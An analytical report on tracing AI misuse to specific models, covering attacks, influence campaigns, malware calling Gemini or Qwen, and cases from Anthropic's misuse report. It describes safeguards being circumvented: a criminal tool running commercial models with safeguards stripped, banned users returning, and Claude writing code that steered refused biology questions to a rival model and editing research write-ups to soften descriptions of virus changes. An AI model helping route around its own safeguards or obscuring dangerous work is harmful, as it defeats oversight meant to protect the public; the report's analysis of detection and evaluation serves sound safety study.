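On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, leaving seven people with minor injuries. The driver, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, died. Six days later, police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The News International reported that the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

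OpenAI said in a statement printed by Carrier Management (2025) that ChatGPT's answers contained information already available on the internet and warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Nothing in the statement indicates that OpenAI had noticed Livelsberger before the explosion. If OpenAI is right about the answers, they may have added little to what he could have found with a search engine, and there would have been less reason for a monitoring system to flag them.

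In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI told WPTV that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, and gave the information to the police. OpenAI already had the records but apparently looked for them only once there was a suspect.

The public learned much more about the chats a year later, when the records came out. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 and said a person who gave the same answers would face murder charges. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

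OpenAI did notice the next attacker before the attack. On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to 1News' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). It contacted the police after the shooting.

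That decision has been disputed ever since. Later in February, OpenAI said that under its new rules it would have passed the messages to police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). In September, British Columbia sued the company, alleging that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled members of the safety team who wanted to contact police (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province bases this allegation on what whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on it.

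Outsiders can't easily judge the decision without the conversations. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page lawsuit that gives an account of some of them. A threshold for reporting violent fiction to police would be difficult to set, because very few of the people who ask for it will ever hurt anyone. With a lower threshold, police would hear about more people like Van Rootselaar, but also about many more who were only writing stories.

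OpenAI may also have failed to detect Van Rootselaar after it banned her. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. If OpenAI did not recognise her on those accounts, it missed her for up to seven months, but a count of detected misusers would still include her as a success.

### Without the lucky step

All these cases became public because something happened that might easily not have. The table gives a guess at what people would know otherwise.

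| Case | What the developer is known to have noticed first | What brought it to light | What people would probably know without that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican breach | OpenAI noticed some attempts; Anthropic has disclosed no earlier flag | The attackers left their chats open | Government data had leaked, perhaps through insiders |
| Firewalls | Unknown, since Amazon named no provider | The attacker left plans and code on an open server | Some organisations had suspicious logins |
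| Website scanner | Unknown | The owner left the server open | Many companies had lost passwords and keys |
| Las Vegas | Nothing disclosed | Police looked into the driver's use of AI | A soldier had blown up a truck |
| Florida State | Nothing disclosed | OpenAI looked for the suspect's account | There had been a shooting, and perhaps what was on the suspect's devices |
| Tumbler Ridge | It flagged and banned one account | The shooter became publicly known | Nothing outside OpenAI |

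In the hacking cases, people would have known about some of the damage but had no reason to connect it to AI, or even to connect one victim with another. A company that lost its passwords to the website scanner had no way of knowing about the 900 others. The open server revealed both the use of AI and the links between victims.

Discovering AI use in the violent crimes depended less on luck, but in each case the police had a suspect almost immediately, and the suspect had apparently made little effort to hide any chatbot use. If the Las Vegas driver had used a private model on a computer that he then destroyed, the police might have solved the crime in the same few days and never learned about the AI. When a crime goes unsolved, the police have no suspect's phone to search, and the developer has no name to look up.

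If Van Rootselaar had changed her mind and not carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, her ban would have been one of a great many, and OpenAI would have had no reason to reconsider its threshold for telling the police. The shooting showed that one decision not to tell them had gone badly, but no similar event reveals which of the other decisions were right.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

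Comparing the cases that developers found with those that outsiders found can overstate the detection rate, because it leaves out cases that nobody found. Anthropic's June 2026 study covered 832 accounts banned for hacking. Suppose that Anthropic had found all of them itself, that each was a separate campaign, and that outsiders then found two campaigns it had missed, the Mexican breach and the website scanner. Dividing 832 by 834 would give a detection rate of 99.8%.

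That would be right only if outsiders had found every campaign that Anthropic missed. If they find one missed campaign in four, there were about 8 missed campaigns and the detection rate is 99%. If they find one in 400, there were about 800 and the rate is 51%. If they find one in 4,000, the rate is 9%. The two cases are equally consistent with all three estimates, and nobody knows how often an attacker leaves a server open and a researcher happens to look at it.

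Knowing that share would not help much with so few cases. Even if outsiders found an average of one in every 400 missed campaigns, the number they actually found could easily be higher or lower by chance. Two finds would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with anything from about 100 to about 2,900 missed campaigns. The detection rate would then be between 22% and 90%.

More cases would narrow that range, but mostly for attackers as careless as these, who left their own files open to anyone.

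The violent crimes are even less suitable. Police look for chat records after an attack, so they don't see the people who asked a chatbot similar questions and did nothing. Chatbots are also so common that many suspects will have used one, so finding ChatGPT on a suspect's phone doesn't show that it helped or that OpenAI had anything to detect.

A single case can still disprove a claim that monitoring catches everything. If Anthropic had not noticed the Mexican attackers, its monitoring missed a weeks-long campaign in which Claude itself had objected to the requests. The Tumbler Ridge case raises a similar doubt about whether bans keep users out. Estimating how often bans fail would require knowing how many other banned users came back under new accounts, and OpenAI can count only the ones it recognised.

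## Tracing a harm back to a particular model

Gambit Security could name the models in the Mexican breach because the attackers had left their conversations in the open. Investigators usually have less to work with, perhaps only a script or a batch of social media posts. To trace a harm to a model and judge the model's part in it, they have to answer four questions:

1. Did the culprit use AI?
2. Which model was it?
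3. Whose service supplied it?
4. Did it make a difference?

Investigators can often answer only one of these questions. Code may look AI-written without revealing which model wrote it. A file may name the model, but if many companies host that model, investigators may not know which one the user went through. A developer may find the whole conversation in its records and still not know whether the user would have succeeded without AI.

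### The AI-built zero-day

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when attackers start to exploit it. The one in Google's May 2026 tracker was in a popular tool for administering computer systems over the web. Criminals had a Python script that exploited the flaw to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but they still needed a valid login. Google warned the tool's developer, who fixed the flaw before the planned mass attack, according to Quartz (2026).

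Google had high confidence that AI had helped, based on the script's structure and content. The script had a textbook layout, detailed help menus and many explanatory comments, like a tutorial. It also contained a made-up severity score. Security organisations rate known flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10, but nobody could have published a rating for a flaw that only the criminals knew about.

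Some of these clues are weak, since many programmers write tidy code with help menus. The made-up score is harder to explain as a person's work. A person could work one out with a public calculator, but a criminal has little reason to put it in a script for private use. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the group had other indicators but declined to discuss them. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, saw the research before publication and called the evidence "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene".

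Unlike a fingerprint, which identifies one person, these clues can be strong evidence that a criminal used AI without showing which model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote 100 of 200 exploit scripts, and that clues like these appear in 60 of the AI-written scripts and 3 of the human-written ones. AI then wrote 60 of the 63 scripts with the clues, or 95%. If five models wrote 20 of the AI scripts each and leave the clues equally often, each model wrote 12 of the 63, or 19%, so the clues don't help investigators choose between the models.

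Google narrowed the choice by ruling models out. It did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, and *'It's here'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the model was most likely not Anthropic's Mythos either. Google can search its records of Gemini traffic but has no such records for Mythos, and its report does not explain why it excluded Gemini. In the invented example, excluding two of the five models raises the chance for each of the others only to 31%. The real list of candidates was much longer because it included OpenAI's models, older Claude models and every open-weight model good enough at programming.

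It also isn't clear what the model did. Google reported high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. However, CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* says that Google had yet to determine whether AI had found the flaw. If a person found it, the criminals mainly got help with programming, which is easy to get and much more common than help finding such a flaw.

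Google has an argument that AI discovered the error. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Ordinary scanners tend to miss this kind of error because they check for crashes and unsafe input, but the best language models are good at detecting it. It is therefore plausible that AI found the error, though skilled people also find logic errors.

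Nobody appears to have publicly named the model since. If Google gave the script to other developers, one of them might be able to identify the model by searching its records for the text. But a developer that deletes conversations after 30 days would no longer have a record of a script written two months earlier.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that by September, Hultquist was assuming that every attacker uses AI in some way. If he is right, investigators will soon learn almost nothing new from finding signs of AI in an attack.

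### Matching text and code by style

OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text in 2023, about six months after releasing it, because it was too inaccurate. Detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several and found that the best commercial one almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while an open-source one did much worse.

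There is also some evidence that software can identify which model wrote a piece of code, at least when nobody has tampered with it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on C programs written by known models. It picked the right model out of five about 95% of the time. It could also tell GPT-4.1's programs from those of the closely related GPT-4o with about 98% accuracy.

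Identifying the model is harder in a criminal case than in this test. Bisztray and colleagues knew that each program came from one of the five models. If a criminal used a sixth, a classifier like theirs would still pick one of the five. The criminal may also have edited the code or asked for a different style. New models appear every few months, and a classifier has to learn each one from examples.

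Developers that train their models on a rival's answers may make harms harder to trace. Anthropic says that Alibaba used transcripts of Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. A model that learns from another's answers will probably pick up some of its habits, so a text that looks like Claude's work could come from Qwen.

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise with a watermark. The model slightly favours certain words over equally good alternatives, and the developer can later test a text for the resulting pattern. Google has used such a watermark, SynthID, on text from Gemini. Rewriting or translating the text weakens the pattern, and code is harder to watermark because there are fewer equally good ways to write a line. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out.

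### Malware that names its model

If an attacker's software specifies which model it uses, investigators can identify the model without guessing from style. PROMPTSPY is a malicious program that gives an attacker hidden access to an Android phone. According to The Next Web, the security company ESET first identified it in February 2026. The program sends Gemini a goal and a description of everything on the phone's screen. Gemini responds with the place to tap or swipe, and PROMPTSPY imitates the gesture. Early reports described how PROMPTSPY used Gemini to stay pinned in the list of recent apps, but Google found that the attacker could give the program other goals.

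PROMPTSPY's code contains the address of Google's AI service and the model name gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which shows that the attacker used AI and identifies the model and its provider. The code doesn't identify the attacker, who can send an infected phone a new API key at any time and may get the key by theft or through a fake account. It also doesn't show how much Gemini contributed. Gemini may save the attacker a lot of work, because similar malware has usually needed a person to steer it, but Google doesn't compare what the attacker achieved with and without Gemini.

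Even when a program's code names a model, the name may not identify the exact version. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in June 2025, requested "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". That label always points to the newest stable release, so the same file could call different versions in different months. Since evaluators test particular versions, an investigator would need the date of each request as well as the file. In this case there was no harm to trace, because PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything.

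APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against real victims in Ukraine in 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator while it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The attackers probably used stolen access codes, so tracing the account would lead to someone else. Alibaba made the model but did not run the service, so it had no obvious way to see the requests.

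The model's part in PROMPTSTEAL was also quite small. It wrote commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents from a few folders. A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware, as earlier malware authors did. Generating them afresh may have made the program harder for security software to recognise, but the attackers could have stolen the documents without AI.

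Some attackers use AI through the victim's own software or accounts. QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and access codes, uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more of them. Which model it uses therefore depends on what the victim has installed, and the request would appear in the developer's records as the victim's. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on AI services there and requested more graphics hardware to run AI. Tracing the account or the bill would lead to the victim.

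### Prompts without a known harm

Sometimes a developer has the prompts but can't find the harm. That was the case with the influence operators who used Gemini, according to Google's May 2026 report. They may never have published their material, or may have rewritten it first. Google says operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were also making material for printed posters, which would be hard to find by searching the internet.

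The same report describes the opposite problem, in which Google had the finished videos but no prompts. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload published doctored videos in which a real journalist appeared to say things they had not said. The voice was close enough to the original for Google to suspect voice cloning, but Google did not name a tool.

In a case from February 2026, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Matching text is far better evidence than style, because six strangers are very unlikely to write the same six tweets independently. But only someone with a copy of the original text can search for it. Even with a copy, OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted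 them.

### Several models in one operation

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a six-part campaign against Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. In one part of the campaign, fake foreign residents would complain to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration. Another part would stir up anger about American tariffs.

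At the end of the month, the user had ChatGPT polish a status report that covered five of the six parts and named a hashtag the campaign had launched. OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. One Pixiv user had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI's models did not appear to have made them.

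The user's other reports described a much larger effort, which they called "cyber special operations". It involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and targeted critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this.

AI probably drew some of the cartoons, but it isn't known which model did, or whether any model helped plan the campaign after ChatGPT refused. ChatGPT did edit the campaign's paperwork, so a database of incidents involving ChatGPT might include the campaign, even though ChatGPT refused to plan it and apparently wrote none of the posts OpenAI found.

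The campaign's poor results are weak evidence of how such an operation does without ChatGPT. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular image on Pixiv had 108. But by the user's account, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which may explain the small audience better than ChatGPT's refusal does. The operators may also have replaced ChatGPT with another model, in which case the results would help compare the two models but would be little evidence of how an operation does without AI.

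Other attackers routinely spread their work across several developers' models. Google saw a hacking group linked to China use a program called Claude-Relay-Service, which pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Suppose one model drafts a script, another fixes its errors and a third adds the comments. Each developer then has part of the conversation, and the finished script may be mostly in the third model's style. To reconstruct the work, the developers would have to compare records, and each would first need a reason to suspect the attacker's account.

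### Relayed requests

A user may be mistaken about which model did the work, as Moonshot's customers were when Claude answered them. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also checked incoming requests for signs of certain programming tools, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of those users' requests to Claude Opus without telling them. These users included engineers building a case-management system for the police in a Chinese city. One of their tools compared people's movements with police records.

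If an investigator later examined one of those engineers' computers, the settings and bills would point to DeepSeek, and the engineer would say the same. A test of the code's style might point to Claude, but the investigator could easily dismiss that as an error. Anthropic would have a record of the request under a relay network's account. Claude wrote the answer, so its evaluation would be the relevant one, but almost all the evidence outside Anthropic would lead the investigator to DeepSeek's.

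Records can also make it look as if a model helped someone when it didn't. Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own model, MiMo, and later replayed them to Claude to make training data. Anthropic found no indication that the customers received Claude's answers. If one of those conversations had been about a crime, Anthropic's records would show Claude answering a criminal's request, even though the criminal had seen only MiMo's answer. An investigator who finds a matching request therefore has to check whether the answer reached the user.

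Criminals who sell AI tools can also mislead their customers about which model they are using. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model, ran on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. A buyer who believed the advertising could honestly confess to using an independent model, and investigators who accepted that account would not think to ask the companies whose models Xanthorox ran on.

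### Open-weight models

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the only record is on that person's computer, in the model's files and any conversations the software saved. Police who seize the computer in time may learn more than they would from a company that deletes its records after 30 days. If the owner has wiped it, police have only the style of the model's output to identify it by.

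The owner can also retrain the model, for example so that it stops refusing requests. Investigators who identify the original model may then rely on an evaluation of a model that behaves quite differently from the retrained one.

Comparing traced harms is misleading when harms are easier to trace to some models than to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals do 100 harmful things with a commercial model and 100 with an open-weight one, and that investigators trace 20% of the harms from the commercial model and 1% of those from the open-weight model. They would count 20 harms from the commercial model and 1 from the open-weight model, even though the actual numbers were equal.

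### Whether the model made a difference

Suppose investigators have the culprit, the model and the whole conversation. They still have to work out whether the crime would have succeeded without the model. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when a worker exposed to radiation gets cancer, because some people get the same cancer without being exposed. They use a formula called the probability of causation:

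(p1 − p0) / p1

For AI misuse, p1 is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model, and p0 is the chance that it would succeed without it. If the model raises the chance from 2% to 5%, the probability of causation is (5 − 2) / 5 = 60%. In 1,000 attempts with the model, 50 succeed. Of those, 20 would have succeeded anyway and 30 needed the model, so a success picked at random has a 60% chance of being one that needed it.

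When the model more than doubles the chance of success, the result passes 50%, which civil courts often treat as "more likely than not". The result can also be high when the model is not much use to most people. In this example, 95% of attempts fail even with the model.

The formula's assumptions may not hold for criminals. The table keeps the 50 successes in 1,000 attempts and changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

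| Situation | Successes that would have happened anyway | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 20 of 50 | 60% |
| The model's users are unusually skilled | 40 of 50 | 20% |
| Half of the users would not have tried without the model | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| The model's bad advice ruined 10 attempts that would have succeeded | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| A rival model would have been nearly as good | 48 of 50 | 4% |

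In the second row, p0 comes from attackers who don't use the model, but p0 in the formula has to describe the same people making the same attempts without it. If skilled attackers prefer the best model, comparing them with attackers who don't use it attributes the effect of their skill to the model.

The third row concerns people who would never have attempted a crime without the model, which can encourage them by making the crime look easy. Their chance of success without the model is zero. An estimate of p0 based only on people who try without AI leaves them out.

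The formula assumes that the model's bad advice never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it. With p1 at 5% and p0 at 2%, 1,000 attempts would produce 50 successes with the model and 20 without it. If the model spoils none of those 20, then 30 of the 50 successes needed it. If it spoils 10, then 40 needed it, and if it spoils all 20, every success did. The true share of successes that needed the model could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

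The last row depends on what "without the model" means. The model accounts for 60% of the successes if the alternative is no AI, and 4% if the alternative is a rival model that would succeed 4.8% of the time. Both figures are correct, but the second comparison matters more and more for uplift, because criminals' alternatives increasingly include other models. If several models are about equally good, each developer can truthfully say that its own model made almost no difference, even though AI as a whole made a large one.

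The formula also treats success as all or nothing. The hacktivist who used stolen keys to Claude broke into at least 14 organisations. If that person would have broken into two of them without Claude, the campaign would have succeeded either way and its probability of causation would be zero, even though Claude would have been responsible for 12 of the 14 break-ins. In such a case, it makes more sense to apply the formula to each organisation separately, or to compare the total damage with and without Claude.

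Investigators can't determine p0 from one case, because they see the attempt succeed with the model but never see the same attempt made without it. The conversation may help them make a better guess. If an attacker was stuck for three weeks, asked a model and finished the next morning, the model probably mattered, though the attacker might have found the answer on a forum a day later. Investigators can't determine p1 from one success either, because failed attempts may have gone unnoticed.

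To estimate p0, researchers need many attempts without the model. They can run a trial that randomly gives some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, but volunteers are not criminals and have less time and less at stake. They can also look at what attackers achieved before the model existed. This method uses real crimes, but it counts everything else that has changed since then as an effect of the model.

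Figures in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) show how uncertain the second method is. Attackers exploited 127 software flaws in 2025, or about 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 17.6 a month. If the rate would have stayed at its 2025 level without better AI, AI accounts for 7 of the 17.6 flaws exploited each month, or 40%.

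But attackers were already using AI in 2025, so that year's rate is a poor baseline for a world without AI. The number of flaws made public each month also doubled between January and August 2026, which gave attackers more to exploit with or without AI. Google attributed the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, not to "a flood of new zero-days". Its senior analyst Kelli Vanderlee said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI easier or more efficient to use on known flaws than to discover new ones.

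## When a case of misuse shows that an evaluation was wrong

An evaluation miss is a wrong judgement about what a model could do or what its safeguards would stop, and a case of misuse doesn't always reveal one. Even when investigators establish that a model helped with a crime, its evaluators may have been right, because they may have said before release that it would sometimes help with crimes of that kind. To find out whether a case reveals a miss, someone has to look up the evaluators' judgement and compare it with what happened.

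Misuse can be consistent with a correct evaluation, as Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 show. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 96.34% of its responses gave no help with the harm, so about 1 in 27 did. Someone who later gets such an answer may have misused the model, but the test results were already reason to expect that this would sometimes happen.

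### Four questions

A case of misuse contradicts an evaluation only if the answers to four questions line up:

1. Did the evaluators test for this harm?
2. What did they predict?
3. Did the model or its safeguards do otherwise?
4. Was the uplift material?

The first question is whether the evaluation covered both the harm and the kind of user involved. Evaluators who tested whether a model could help a biology student make a weapon made no claim about how much it could help a professor. If they didn't test for the harm at all, they made no prediction that the case could contradict. The case may still show that nobody thought to test for that harm, provided the uplift was material.

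The second question can be hard to answer when the prediction is a rate. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian user who was building spying tools and had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused. The user had free accounts on Claude.ai, where 98.54% of Opus 5's responses to harmful requests were harmless. Anthropic doesn't say which model the user had, so that rate serves only as an illustration. Anthropic also gives only the proportion of requests refused, not the number made, and the conclusion depends on that number. If the user made 10 such requests, a model with that rate would answer at least one of them 14% of the time, so the case hardly counts against the rate. If the user made 100 and Claude answered 10, the chance of a result at least that bad is about 2 in a million, so the rate was almost certainly wrong for requests like these.

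Answering the third question requires knowing which model the person used and which safeguards were on at the time. The fourth question excludes trivial leaks, such as a paragraph anyone could find in a textbook. Uplift is material if the user got substantially further than they would have with the other means they had. The probability of causation requires the same comparison.

None of the questions is about the user's intent. If a well-meaning student gets more help from a model than its evaluators thought possible, that shows the evaluators were wrong. Ordinary use can therefore reveal evaluation errors too, if someone is looking for them.

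### Five biology projects

Intent matters, though, in describing the five biology cases in Anthropic's report. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic did not claim this. It described the users as working scientists, withheld their names and countries, and said it was not asserting that they intended harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the most suspicious project was meant to produce a weapon. The users got around Anthropic's restrictions on where Claude is available, but if misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, it isn't clear that any of the five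 cases was misuse.

Anthropic is also the only judge of how much its models helped, because it has the conversations and nobody outside the company has published an assessment of them.

A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models.

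Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 with its lighter set of safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic judged the model well below the level at which it could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The evidence came entirely from automated tests, with uneven results. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one long virology exercise and 0.17 on the other.

The main prediction was about beginners, so it didn't cover the bird flu researcher, who was not one. But Anthropic also holds that these two models can't do expert-level biology research, which implies that an expert would get little from them. After examining the exchanges, Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical. If that estimate is right, the case is consistent with the evaluation.

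"Clerical" understates some of this help, however. Anthropic says it included coming up with studies, designing them, and deciding which experiments to put first. On a test of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.22, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.36. The researcher also found Claude useful enough to switch to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4. Anthropic is probably right that the uplift was small, since answering exam questions is very different from planning good research. A few outside virologists could check this by reading a sample of the messages.

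**Chikungunya.** In May 2026 a user asked for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and at escaping the immune system. Anthropic was already treating models of that generation as able to help with known biological weapons, and relied on classifiers to stop them from doing so. A classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so on this point the prediction was correct.

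The research continued anyway. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology questions away from Claude, because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also edited write-ups of the chikungunya research, and these now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

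Anthropic failed to keep these people out, but it's unclear whether Anthropic had predicted that it could. The Opus 5 system card, for example, lists threat intelligence among the protections against biological misuse but doesn't estimate how often banned users return. The editing probably gave the scientists little uplift, since they had already done the work. The competitor's model may have helped them more. If it did, that developer's evaluation is the one to check, and Anthropic can't tell from its records what the model answered.

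The case that comes closest to contradicting a system card involves orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. The work was for a state-associated laboratory with access to high-containment facilities. The project's stated aim was to understand how to weaken a virus, and the classifiers did not block the requests.

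In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with people, because it did not think the model surpassed Mythos 5. It made the same judgement about a later model, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much that judgement depended on evaluations involving human experts.

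Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic ranked it lower, partly because of a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one delivered 17 designs and the other none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that such habits limit Opus 5's ability to replace the strategic judgement that open-ended research requires.

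Choosing a central hypothesis takes that sort of judgement, and Opus 5 finished the application in an hour. But the application may be mediocre, and Anthropic doesn't report that any specialist graded it. The threshold also requires designing and deploying a weapon, which is far more than planning a study. Anthropic even predicted in the card that the model would be useful in biology, "reaching and even exceeding expert-level performance in some domains". On the published evidence, then, the case doesn't contradict the card. It would become a serious problem for the card if outside virologists repeatedly gave the draft a 4 on the 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1.

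Whether a case of misuse shows that an evaluation was wrong also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. According to The Next Web, the threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" with new weapons, but by August 2026 it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Drafting a state laboratory's research plan could well count as significant help. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Under the newer wording, a model can give such a laboratory a lot of help without crossing the threshold, so that help alone would not show that the evaluators were wrong.

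The customer might not have got the draft from Fable 5 as first released. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked, while it gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as the older Opus 4.8. People can reasonably disagree with that decision about how much biology to allow, but it was not a failure of the classifier.

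The last two projects involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and software for designing variations on them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research program, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of them vague in progress reports. This instruction could be a sign of something sinister, or it could reflect ordinary research secrecy.

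Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through, and Anthropic says this was by design. The classifier is supposed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were professionals working on new compounds, which can't spread from person to person. The safeguards therefore worked as Anthropic had said they would.

It is harder to say whether the models did more than evaluators expected. Anthropic doesn't name the models or estimate the uplift in either project, so readers can't compare the projects with a particular system card. If Anthropic made a mistake, it was leaving this kind of work without a barrier. Anthropic has moved some way towards that view, since it now thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biology skills is through programs for trusted users.

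### The rocket engineers in Yemen

The case of the cell of engineers in northern Yemen is a better candidate for a harm that nobody had tested for. The engineers were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic one. They used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

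Anthropic had tested whether its models would refuse to help with weapons. For Haiku 4.5, it ran conversations of up to 15 turns, some about "deadly weapons", in which a simulated user began with an innocent explanation and gradually drifted away from it. The model responded badly in no more than 5% of conversations in any category. This kind of test measures whether a model notices where a conversation is going, but not whether the model can write working guidance software or what happens when someone spreads the work over many separate sessions, as the engineers did.

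The Opus 5 system card also mentions weapons development. It assesses the danger of AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and gives weapons development as one example of a field where this would matter. It concludes that the danger doesn't apply to Opus 5 because the model had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress and couldn't replace Anthropic's scientists. Both reasons concern AI research and provide little evidence about missile development. Even a direct test against that threshold would not have covered a small cell in Yemen, because the threshold concerns large, top-tier research teams.

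Anthropic published the missing kind of test on September 10, 2026, the same day the misuse report came out. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), each model had to write software to fly a simulated drone. The model could test its code on a limited number of flights and revise it after each one. The table gives some of the results, including those for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

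| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 53% | 5% | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 17% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a marked, still target | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Drop payloads within 5 metres of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

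No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. When the simulation cut off GPS near the destination, Opus 5 still got within 5 metres of it on about a third of its flights, while Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away.

Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 at hitting vehicles. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Opus 5 as no more dangerous than Mythos 5 in the areas the company assessed. That judgement may have been correct for biology, but developers can't assume that the model with the higher overall rating is also the more dangerous one in a field they haven't tested.

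These tests still don't settle the Yemen case. They involve small drones rather than rockets and run entirely in simulation. Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. It considers the scores a floor, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and the engineers had both. Anthropic also doesn't say which Claude model the engineers used, and the table shows how much the scores depend on the model.

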